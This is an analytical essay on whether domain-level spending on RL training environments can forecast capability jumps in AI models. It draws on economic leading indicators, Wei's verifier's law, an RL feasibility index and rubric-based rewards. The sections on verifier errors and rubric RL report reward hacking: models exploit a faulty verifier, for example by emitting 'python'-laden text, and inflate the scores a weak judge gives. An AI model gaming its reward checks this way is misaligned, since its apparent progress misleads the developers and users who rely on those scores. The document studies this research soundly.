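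Changes in how people test a model can also look like progress. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple setup with three software tools, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The 29-point gap came entirely from the software around the model and the way it was prompted.

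Scoring rules can have a similar effect. If a model must get ten steps right in a row to complete a task, and its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each step would show a gain of 15 points, while an all-or-nothing test would show a gain of 49. A tracker therefore needs scores from the same version of a test, with the same scoring and a similar setup.

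### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have tried to forecast turning points in the economy from early signs since the 1930s. The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, has published the main US indexes since the mid-1990s. Its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts economic indicators by timing. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy and define its ups and downs. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn earlier, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn later. According to the organisation's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022), the leading index is meant to forecast the coincident index.

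For AI, the coincident indicator would be the scores of newly released models in a domain. Developers' orders for environments are the closest equivalent to manufacturers' new orders, because a developer has to get the tasks before it can train on them. Customer spending on models for financial work would probably lag. Venture funding may lag too, as it did for Fleet and Halluminate.

Here, a leading indicator is a quantity that changes before capability does and also improves forecasts of capability beyond what the existing trend gives. Lead time is the interval between the change in the indicator and the rise in capability that follows.

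Spending on environments, broken down by domain, does badly on at least three of the six tests that the Conference Board expects an indicator to pass.

| Test | What it requires | Environment spending by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | the series moves with the cycle | unclear without a dated record for each domain |
| Consistent timing | it leads by a similar pattern each time | unclear, for the same reason |
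| Economic significance | there is a logical reason for the timing | good, since practice comes before improvement |
| Statistical adequacy | someone collects the data reliably | poor, since most figures are leaks, estimates or vendors' claims |
| Smoothness | monthly movements aren't too erratic | poor, since one big contract can dominate |
| Currency | figures come out promptly | poor, since reports come late or never |

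Few economic series pass all six either. The Conference Board rejects every quarterly series as too slow and combines ten monthly series into its leading index because no single one is good enough.

Its record is an example of a respectable early warning. Under an old rule of thumb, three monthly falls in a row are a sign of recession. Between 1959 and 1999, the handbook's table lists 13 such runs outside recessions (its text says 12). Nine came within a year of a recession or just as one began, and four were false alarms. Requiring four falls in a row removed two of the false alarms, but the rule then matched only three of the six recessions.

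A better rule requires a fall of a certain size over six months, with more than half of the ten series falling. It picked up all six recessions, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones. Its lead time averaged five and a half months but ranged from zero to 12. Similarly, orders for finance environments from four developers would be a more convincing sign than one large order from a single company.

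Economists who study financial crises have also had to choose how long a warning stays in force. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart count an indicator that crosses a threshold as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. They set the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. Edison extended and tested the system in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it did fairly well on some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. A 24-month window would be far too long for AI, because most domains improve so much in two years that almost any warning would appear to come true.

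### Two meanings of "before any benchmark shows it"

People who hope to use spending as an early warning sometimes say it would reveal a new ability before any benchmark does. This could mean that the spending comes before scores rise on an existing test. In that case, a tracker can measure the lead time by comparing the date of the order with the date when scores rose above their earlier trend.

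An early sign could also mean that the spending comes before anyone has built a test for the ability. Such a warning would be more valuable, because nobody else would be watching, but also much harder to verify. With no earlier scores there is no trend, so the first result on a new test can't be a spike. AI Impacts won't assess a point with fewer than two earlier ones. Even after the test appears, most models may score near zero on it for a while, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new tests for this reason.

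Running the new test on older models, if they are still available, can partly fill in the missing trend. But the choice of test may itself depend on where developers are spending money. Halluminate's finance benchmark, for example, measures the ability that developers were already paying the company to improve.

Developers prefer tasks that their model already passes occasionally, which complicates both meanings. Buying such tasks partly reflects an ability that has begun to appear, so the purchase might be an early sign of the move from occasional to reliable success.

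### Four premises

For spending on a domain to warn of a spike there, four things have to be true:

1. Training in a domain raises ability in that domain.
2. Most of the gain stays in that domain.
3. Developers place orders months before they release the model trained on them.
4. Outsiders can see the orders, broken down by domain.

Training does raise scores on similar tasks, but flawed tasks weaken the link between money and results, as the SWE-Gym audit showed.

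If training in one domain improves ability in many others, spending on coding environments would also raise ability in finance and law. Total spending might then predict the field's overall pace, but its split between domains would be a poor guide to where ability would rise. Experiments on transfer, meaning improvement in one domain caused by training in another, directly test how widely gains spread.

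The lead time between ordering environments and releasing a model includes building and checking the tasks, training on them and testing the finished model. No developer publishes these dates. One commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an essay about environments, suggested using chatbots to estimate how long a company takes to catch up after an idea has proved itself. By this account, Anthropic needed about a year and a half to match OpenAI, and Google needed more than two years. Those companies were learning a whole new method, though. A company that already runs RL at scale should need much less time to add a domain, so the lead time might shrink to a few months.

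The visibility of orders may be the biggest practical obstacle. Most contracts are private, and in-house building leaves almost no public trace.

If orders for environments come late or stay secret, spending could still cause the spikes, and developers could forecast them from their own accounts, but outsiders would get no warning. If training gains spread to every domain, outsiders could not tell which domain would jump, even if they knew every order in detail.

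### Greenblatt's case that better environments are already part of the trend

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that better environments will produce a jump. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he responds to the argument that developers had scaled up RL with poor environments and that progress would leap once they got good ones. He replies that developers had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that this probably drove a substantial part of the progress in those years. Since the trend already includes these improvements, he expects progress to stay roughly on trend if environments keep improving and to fall below it if they stop.

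He thinks this is how technological trends generally work. Many advances add up to a smooth curve, though each feels enormous to the people working on it. In about 20 years of AI, he counts perhaps two breakthroughs that massively broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly the scaling up of pretraining. He therefore estimates about one a decade, though he would accept anything from one every seven years to one every 20. He considers RL and reasoning models a smaller advance that probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than trend.

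Greenblatt also considers the objection that developers may have only recently started taking environment quality seriously, so the benefits haven't arrived yet. He answers that the people and money now going into environments came from other work that was probably almost as useful, and that developers have always shifted effort in this way. He accepts that environments could be a much better use of resources than everything else, but sees little public evidence that they are.

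AI models might also soon build good environments themselves, which would remove the bottleneck. Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually, since models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that a model would first need to complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time, which he put about three years away.

He gives less weight to the idea that developers have been mishandling their largest training runs and will make faster progress once they stop. They keep moving to larger runs on new computers, so they will always make mistakes, and even a fourfold gain in effective computing power is worth only about half a year of progress. He also doubts that whatever OpenAI did to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad will matter much elsewhere. He expects it to add less than three months of progress in software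 engineering.

He thought that developers might reasonably put a twentieth of their budgets into environments, which could easily come to a billion dollars. In his view, a developer could spend that much and still only keep up with the trend, so a large total isn't evidence of a coming spike.

The commenters' best criticism is of his assumption that developers were already allocating their effort well. One pointed out that AI companies are short of people and of the ability to test ideas, so it is risky to assume that everything useful is already "priced in". This fits the environment market, where vendors' shortage of skilled managers may have left developers with fewer good environments than they wanted. If that shortage eased suddenly, progress could beat the trend, but shortages of this kind usually ease slowly. Another commenter noted that METR's trend is noisy and has only about two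 years of good data, so "on trend" is a loose standard.

Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that several new models exceeded his expectations and that the time horizon METR measures doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expects it to be faster. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimates that the models' time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

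His trend forecasts were wrong here, but that only partly supports the people he was arguing with. He became more confident in RL, but he attributes the gains on these tasks mostly to the models' ability to write their own tests and keep correcting their work, and he expects more from better surrounding software and larger pretraining runs. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought models could do the very long tasks mainly because those tasks were easy to split up and delegate. Neither explanation requires a sudden improvement in the environments that developers buy.

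### Which domains move when the total stays on trend

Greenblatt's 2025 argument is about the overall pace of progress, which he judges mainly by software engineering. Even if he is right about that pace, spending could still show which domains will speed up. Suppose four domains each gain 10 points a year, and then a developer shifts effort from law to finance. The next year finance gains 15 points, law gains 5 and the other two gain 10 each. The average gain is still 10 points, even though finance has spiked.

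His reply about shifting effort makes this more plausible. If new work on environments displaces other work that was nearly as useful, total progress barely changes but the mix does. In his 2026 essay, he also suggests that a model's judgement in a field comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in that field, and doesn't currently carry over well to others. He estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, fields without much RL should fall behind.

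Some evidence suggests that domains improve separately. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that open models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these ceilings to one period's models and checked them against the next period's, up to early 2025. The old ceilings still fit well on four of six tests, but the ceiling on difficult mathematics kept rising. Something other than the amount of pretraining was improving mathematics. RL on problems with checkable answers is an obvious possible cause, though this comparison can't confirm it.

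However, there is limited room for domain-specific forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues cite research in which a single number for general ability explained around 80% of the variation in models' test scores. In Ho and colleagues' data, one number explained 71% of the variation on average for tests with more than 25 results and 81% for tests with more than 40. A spending indicator can only help predict the remaining variation, some of which is noise.

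Greenblatt's argument also applies within each domain. Developers have been raising their spending on coding environments for some time, so coding's trend already reflects that growth, and another large coding budget may add nothing to the forecast. Finance has a much shorter history of environment spending, so a new programme there should be more informative than a bigger one in coding. The useful signal is therefore an unexpected change in a domain's spending growth compared with its past, rather than the amount spent, which would always be highest in coding.

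A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 essay made roughly this kind of forecast. They expected progress to come first on well-defined problems where developers had in-house expertise, such as competitive programming. Next would come open-ended work where developers had that expertise, such as ordinary software engineering, and then open-ended work where they lacked it. OpenAI was hiring finance professionals that week to help build tests for financial agents. The commenter noted that ChatGPT's agent was still weak at spreadsheets and terrible at slides, and expected that to change in six to 12 months.

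This has the signal, domain and window that a warning needs. But the commenter didn't specify how much improvement would count, or how much they would have expected without the hiring, so almost any progress on spreadsheets would have made the prediction look right.

### How to test the indicator

A proper test needs many warnings, including the ones that failed. In an invented example, we track five domains over four half-year periods, or 20 domain-periods. We decide beforehand what counts as a spike, what counts as a warning and how long a warning lasts. Spikes occur in five of the 20 domain-periods, and the spending data give eight warnings, four of them correct.

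| | Spike | No spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No warning | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The usual measures come straight from the table:

- hit rate: 4 of 5 spikes had a warning, or 80%
- false-alarm rate: 4 of the 15 periods without a spike had a warning, or 27%
- precision: 4 of 8 warnings were right, or 50%
- base rate: 5 of 20 periods had a spike, or 25%

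The hit rate alone means little, because a tracker that gave a warning every time would score 100%. Precision is more useful for someone deciding whether to act, but it has to be compared with the base rate. Here a warning raises the chance of a spike from 25% to 50%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 1 in 12, about 8%. Economists sometimes divide the false-alarm rate by the hit rate, which gives 0.33 here. A ratio of 1 would mean the indicator was useless.

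These results are good, but the sample is small. Eight warnings placed at random among the 20 periods would catch at least four of the five spikes about 6% of the time. A tracker that tried several definitions of a spike and reported the best would get a result this good by luck much more often. The periods also aren't independent, since one strong new model can raise capability in all five domains at once. And 20 periods may be close to the most that the real record can offer, because the specialist market only began growing quickly in 2025.

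The tracker should also test a simple baseline on the same periods, such as issuing warnings for whichever domains improved fastest in the previous half-year. If that rule also gets four of eight warnings right, the spending data have added nothing, despite the 80% hit rate.

### The trend forecasts that spending has to beat

Pimpale and colleagues offer a more demanding comparison. They tested six ways of forecasting the best models' scores, using 38 models and six tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. Two methods predicted a test score directly from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. The other four used the date or the computing to predict a model's general ability, then predicted the test score from that. These four measured general ability by either a summary of the model's scores across several tests or its Elo rating, which is based on people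 choosing between two models' answers on the site Chatbot Arena.

They divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on, so that every forecast was for models released after the ones used for fitting. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training computing |
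|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through summary of test scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The date and a measure of general ability were enough to predict test scores to within about 8 to 10 points. To be worth using, spending data would have to reduce that error on models the forecaster hadn't yet seen. Spending data might help predict when one domain will pull ahead, which the date-based methods can't do because they assume that general ability rises steadily and that scores on each test depend on it in a fixed way.

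Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo version, which needs only public data, to forecast three tests of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. For Cybench, a test of cyberattack skills, they predicted 55% and 66%. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, around December 2026, but with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

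These forecasts are a weaker standard than the 8-to-10-point errors suggest. The back-test included no agent tests, and it used models built mostly before reasoning models became common, which Pimpale and colleagues say may make their predictions too low. Some of its test windows were only two months long. A spending signal would be most useful six to 12 months ahead, so a tracker would first have to find out how well the trend alone predicts that far ahead.

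## Whether verifiable tasks improve first

If AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, forecasters could also rank domains by how easy they are to check, without waiting for a leaked contract to reveal spending. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that progress would depend largely on where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems.

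### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out the idea in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Engineers take years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks, such as inventing a new diet, are harder to check than to do.

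His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what the good solutions are
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- scalability: a developer can check many solutions at once
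- low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse

Wei argues that a model learns most when training adjusts its weights many times and each adjustment carries a lot of information. His firmest prediction is that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by guessing and checking.

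As evidence, he points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because even if AI had improved just as quickly at work that is hard to check, few well-known benchmarks would show it.

Wei also argues that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition mathematics answer, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading every line. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers would speed up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but some answers would still need looking up. Much of what environment vendors sell is this kind of preparation, so spending can make a domain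 more verifiable.

### Four tasks measured against the conditions

Wei mentions all four of the tasks below but doesn't rate them condition by condition, so these ratings are rough judgements.

| Condition | Competition mathematics answer | Website | Essay | Study of a new diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | yes | mostly, except for its design | no | yes, in principle |
| Speed | seconds, with an answer key | minutes by hand, seconds with tests | often slower than writing it | years |
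| Scalability | yes | yes, with tests | only with a language model as judge | no, each diet needs its own participants |
| Low noise | good, though a lucky guess passes | fair, since tests miss some faults | poor | poor, since people differ and stray from the diet |
| Continuous reward | no, only right or wrong | yes, the share of tests passed | yes, with a rubric | yes, since health varies by degree |

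The mathematics answer meets every criterion except continuous reward. Wei suggests averaging right-or-wrong scores over many problems. That gives a smooth measure of the model's performance, but it doesn't help GRPO much, because the average doesn't show which of eight failed attempts at the same problem came closest.

The quality of an essay and the effects of a diet are both hard to check, but for different reasons. People disagree about what makes an essay good, though a developer can help by paying experts to write down criteria. Most people would accept the result of a large, careful diet trial, but it would take years, and paying more experts wouldn't shorten it.

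*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can be perfectly accurate when the acceptable answers depend on something the prompt leaves out, such as which of two editors will read an essay. Having many acceptable answers isn't a problem in itself, since a verifier can allow for them.

### A law, a tendency or a definition

Wei writes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an RL environment. If so, the law means little more than that developers can most easily train AI on tasks for which they can build training environments, which is close to true by definition. The prediction that AI will solve all solvable, verifiable tasks is more substantive, but it is hard to disprove because a defender can always say that a task AI keeps failing at wasn't solvable.

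Alperen Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, offers prime factorisation as a counterexample. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the primes, but the check doesn't show how wrong a wrong answer is, so a model can't learn much by comparing its attempts. Keles accepts that a model might learn to carry out the division procedure step by step, but he doesn't think people mean this when they say a model is getting better at something. He therefore revised his slogan from "Verifiability is the Limit" to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit".

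Factorisation fails Wei's continuous-reward condition, but so do coding tasks graded only pass or fail, and AI has improved quickly at those. The difference is probably that models sometimes succeed at the coding tasks, which gives training something to reinforce.

Whether a check separates better attempts from worse ones also depends on the model making the attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests whether models can write code that reproduces one particular experiment. When attempts are graded pass or fail, almost all of them fail until GPT-5, and the ability seems to appear all at once. When they are graded by how many of 14 requirements they meet, models improve from GPT-3.5 onwards. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for RL because the attempts were all so bad. This is only one task, but it suggests that a domain can become trainable without any change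 in the task or the verifier.

The word "proportional" in Wei's law is doubtful as well. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. Random errors slowed learning but barely affected the final result. The outcome was much worse when the verifier consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer:

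- When it accepted answers that were close to correct, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and their real accuracy fell to almost zero.

In one comparison, the verifier with the lower overall error rate caused a collapse, while a verifier with more errors caused only a plateau. So a verifier's errors must be hard for a model to exploit as well as rare, and a developer may not find out whether they are exploitable until training is under way.

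Even an accurate verifier doesn't guarantee that RL will help. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a model first learned to diagnose broken training jobs by imitating example answers. RL with a program as verifier then added only 0.22 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On unfamiliar problems it added 0.33 points, a detectable but tiny gain. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, so RL had little variation to learn from. The RL run had only 60 steps, and a longer one might have done more.

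Verifiable tasks therefore seem to tend to improve first, though with many exceptions. To use verifiability for forecasting, researchers have to measure it separately from how well AI already does the work. Otherwise they may label tasks verifiable just because AI is good at them.

### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimates how feasible it would be to build an RL environment for each of 17,951 tasks across the whole American economy. The tasks come from O\*NET, a database that breaks down 894 occupations. Language models score each task using a rubric that the researchers developed with RL experts.

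The scoring model first checks whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, as with laying bricks, the task scores zero. The main scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced usable scores for 17,893 tasks and classified 43.9% of them as needing a physical body.

The model scores the remaining 10,045 tasks from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, with 10 being ideal for RL. It has to write a justification before giving each score. The last column of the table shows the average score for tasks that passed the gate.

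| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | a program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Environment simulability | a digital copy of the setting is cheap to make | 5.6 |
| State observability | all the relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | one instance is much like another, and the expertise needed is narrow | 4.4 |
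| Sequential decision depth | few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback density | signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool accessibility | the model can work through code or text instead of graphical screens | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | the work leaves a finished product that a grader can judge on its own | 6.6 |

Each task's index is its average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

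index = (average score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

Suppose a bookkeeping task scores 8, 9, 7, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 8. The average is 7.75, so the index is (7.75 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 = 75.

The eight dimensions have equal weight, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A task that scored 1 on verification and 10 on everything else would have an index of 87.5, even though nobody could tell a good attempt from a bad one. Such cases are probably rare, because the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, with one common factor accounting for 69% of the variation in scores. Still, Wei's law suggests treating verification as a second gate.

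An occupation's index is the average for its tasks, weighted by each task's importance to the job. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders at 75.5, payroll clerks at 75.2 and order clerks at 74.3. Travel agents and tax preparers also score above 70. Dishwashers, stonemasons and hotel cleaners are among the 47 occupations that score exactly zero. Among broad occupational groups, computer and mathematical jobs have the highest average (56.1) and construction jobs the lowest (7.6).

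Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The three models' results correlated at 0.965 to 0.971 for occupations and 0.868 to 0.898 for individual tasks, and their results on the physical gate matched for about 94% to 95% of tasks. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, averaging 33.1 across occupations compared with about 29 for the other two, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

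This agreement shows that the rubric is clear, but the three models could all be wrong in the same way. All three received the same instructions, which state that RL drives much of AI's progress and works best on verifiable tasks. They were also instructed to allow for methods that could plausibly arrive within five years, including better language-model judges, so the index is partly their forecast of how language models will be trained.

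### The missing test against later gains

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink do not check the index against later improvements in AI ability. They call validating it against observed automation a natural next step. That would still be an indirect test of AI ability, because companies may adopt AI for work it does badly or be slow to adopt it for work it does well.

They do compare the index with an older one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated which tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. Across all occupations, the correlation is 0.91. Among tasks that pass the physical gate, it falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 with Eloundou's human ratings. Most of the overall agreement comes from both indices giving low scores to physical work. They often disagree about digital work, and the comparison can't show which is the better guide.

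Some of the disagreements between the two indices would make good tests. Railroad conductors and power plant operators rank high on RL feasibility and low on the older index, because their work involves little text but has clear outcomes and immediate feedback. Musicians and chief executives rank the other way round. If AI improved at railway operations sooner than at strategic planning, that would favour the new index.

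A tracker could also score the tasks as they looked in 2024 and compare the scores with what happened next. But current models' training data probably includes a lot about which tasks AI has mastered since then, which could influence their scores. Older models or human raters who haven't seen the later results would give a fairer test.

### Data and the path of automation

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a theory of why some tasks might become automated before others. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and machines' productivity at a task depends on the available data about it:

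productivity = f × dataᵑ

Here f measures how well data about the task turns into productivity, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. If η is 0.5, quadrupling the data doubles productivity. Doing the task produces more data, which improves the machines so that they can do more of the task.

How far automation goes in the long run depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task's output for another's. If substitution is difficult, machines eventually do almost everything, although the last tasks take a very long time to automate. If it's easy, firms may put a growing share of their machines into tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation can remain partial. When data from one task also helps with others, a core of closely linked tasks can be automated quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind.

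Farboodi and colleagues mention verifiability as one possible reason for f to differ between tasks, alongside others such as whether rich video data exists. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink overstate this when they describe Farboodi and colleagues as arguing that verifiability and frequent reward signals are the main factors in how useful a task's data is.

Their treatment of tasks that AI can't yet do at all is more relevant to environment spending. Using AI on such tasks produces no useful data, so the AI industry hires experts to produce it. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start" problem and expect it to pass. They suggest representing it by subtracting a fixed amount C from the formula, so that machines are useless until they have (C ÷ f)^(1/η) units of data. With η at 0.5, halving f quadruples the data needed. If a hard-to-check domain has a low f, it could need far more purchased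 data before AI is any use there.

Developers might therefore spend heavily on a domain before their AI models are useful in it, then spend less once customers' use provides data instead. Trackers could then see spending fall while ability was still rising. This is only a theoretical possibility, because the main model doesn't include environment purchases or calendar dates, and its formula draws on research into pretraining rather than RL.

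### Turning expert judgement into a reward

A developer can get past a cold start in a hard-to-check field by paying experts for rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives each criterion a weight. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If four criteria have weights of 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that meets one criterion weighted 1 and the one weighted 0.7 scores 1.7 ÷ 3 = 0.57. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that checking against a single correct answer is the special case with only one criterion.

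Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, trained a model with seven billion weights on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physicians' scoring criteria. These were the scores with different kinds of reward:

- a judge rating each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric: 23.9%
- model-written rubrics without reference answers: 32.0%
- human-written rubrics: 34.8%
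- model-written rubrics based on reference answers: 35.9%

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones when the model writing them could see a good answer. A developer might therefore spend its money on reference answers instead of rubrics, and an outsider looking only for rubric contracts would miss that spending. The size of the gains is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the results.

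Surge, which sells expert-written training data, reports larger gains in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers trained a model with four billion weights on 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On new prompts of the same kind, the share of criteria the model met rose by 15.5 percentage points, which brought it close to a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training.

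The experts also had to test the criteria they wrote, by editing a sample response so that it should fail and then checking that the judge's verdict changed. One criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart", so the expert had to define alliteration more precisely. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 1,000 such prompts would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, which is small enough to fit within an ordinary contract.

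Some methods need even less expert time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 examples of rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric and combined it with an automatic measure of search quality. With the combined reward, the attempts in a group received different rewards 44% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the model had far more to learn from. Search results improved modestly, by up to about 6% to 7%.

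Bansal and colleagues tested the method on a public set of questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward checks whether the retrieved passages contain those answers. So despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that the method works without exact answers. Financial questions that only an expert can judge would be a harder test.

Researchers have extended rubrics to other professional work. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) applies them to documents, slides and spreadsheets. A judge model receives images of the finished pages, plus the values and formulas from each spreadsheet. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples improved a small model's performance on research tasks. Rubrics can also help where exact answers exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in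 which combining exact checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

### What rubrics fail to capture

The main problem with rubrics is reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained models with either a weak or a strong judge. They then had three leading models check the criteria that each trained model newly met according to its training judge, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

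With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the same model Gunjal and colleagues had used. A typical mistake was to give full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part.

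The damage also appeared on HealthBench. The model's score with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score with the strong judge kept rising.

A better judge didn't solve every problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including certain content, and the training produced more content.

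*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge, and proposes a one-line change to the reward so that formulaic answers earn less. Fixes like this may help, but a rise on a rubric-scored benchmark is weaker evidence of a jump in capability than a rise on a test with exact answers. Anyone tracking capabilities should at least look for scores from a different judge, preferably including comparisons made without a rubric.

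### Feasibility compared with spending

Feasibility scores have practical advantages over spending data. They are public, they cover every American occupation, and anyone can recalculate them for the cost of some language-model calls. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index identifies where RL can be used, and that the timing depends on labour costs and investment.

A warning mainly needs to indicate timing. In the hypothetical test with five domains and four half-year periods, a fixed feasibility score would give each domain the same forecast in every period. The score might identify the domains that spike most often, but not the half-year in which a domain would spike. Spending can change from one period to the next, so it could at least indicate when a spike would occur.

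Developers' investment also hasn't followed the feasibility ranking. Data entry keyers score 76 and computer and mathematical occupations average 56, yet coding received the most money first. Commercial value is a likely reason, because the fixed cost of building an environment is hard to justify for low-paid work or tasks that few people do. Developers also employ many programmers who can judge the results.

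Some high-scoring jobs may have no environments for sale. The best-known vendors concentrate on software, finance and office work, and it's unclear whether anyone sells environments for railway dispatching or power plant control. If AI improves at these jobs anyway, companies may be building environments privately, or gains from other training may carry over. If it doesn't, that would suggest that feasibility isn't enough without investment.

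The opposite case is a domain with poor verification and growing investment, such as law or clinical advice. A feasibility score based on today's methods would rank these domains low, but a sudden rise in spending on expert rubrics might show that developers expect to be able to train models in them. Spending data should add the most information here, because the spending may itself be making training more feasible. Spending data adds less in a domain like routine bookkeeping, where answers are already checkable and models would probably improve with modest investment.

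Spending and the free feasibility index also overlap, because developers prefer to buy tasks that work well in training. Spending in an easily checked domain may therefore mostly reflect its feasibility. To test whether spending data improves predictions, a tracker would compare domains with similar feasibility and see whether those with faster spending growth improved sooner. If they didn't, the index alone would predict improvement just as well.

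## How far training gains spread beyond the trained domain

Feasibility scores and spending data are both broken down by domain, so they don't capture any effect that training on code, for example, has on finance tasks. The more gains spread between domains, the more this omission misleads forecasters.

One way to measure transfer is to compare the gain a domain gets from training elsewhere with the gain from the same amount of its own training:

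transfer ratio = gain in B from training on A ÷ gain in B from training on B

Suppose a developer spends $90 million on coding and $10 million on law, and every $10 million raises the funded domain by one point. If none of that gain spreads to the other domain (a ratio of 0), coding gains 9 points and law gains 1, in proportion to the spending. If all of it spreads (a ratio of 1), both gain 10 points and only total spending matters. If half of it spreads (a ratio of 0.5), coding gains 9.5 points and law gains 5.5, and more than four-fifths of law's gain comes from money spent on coding.

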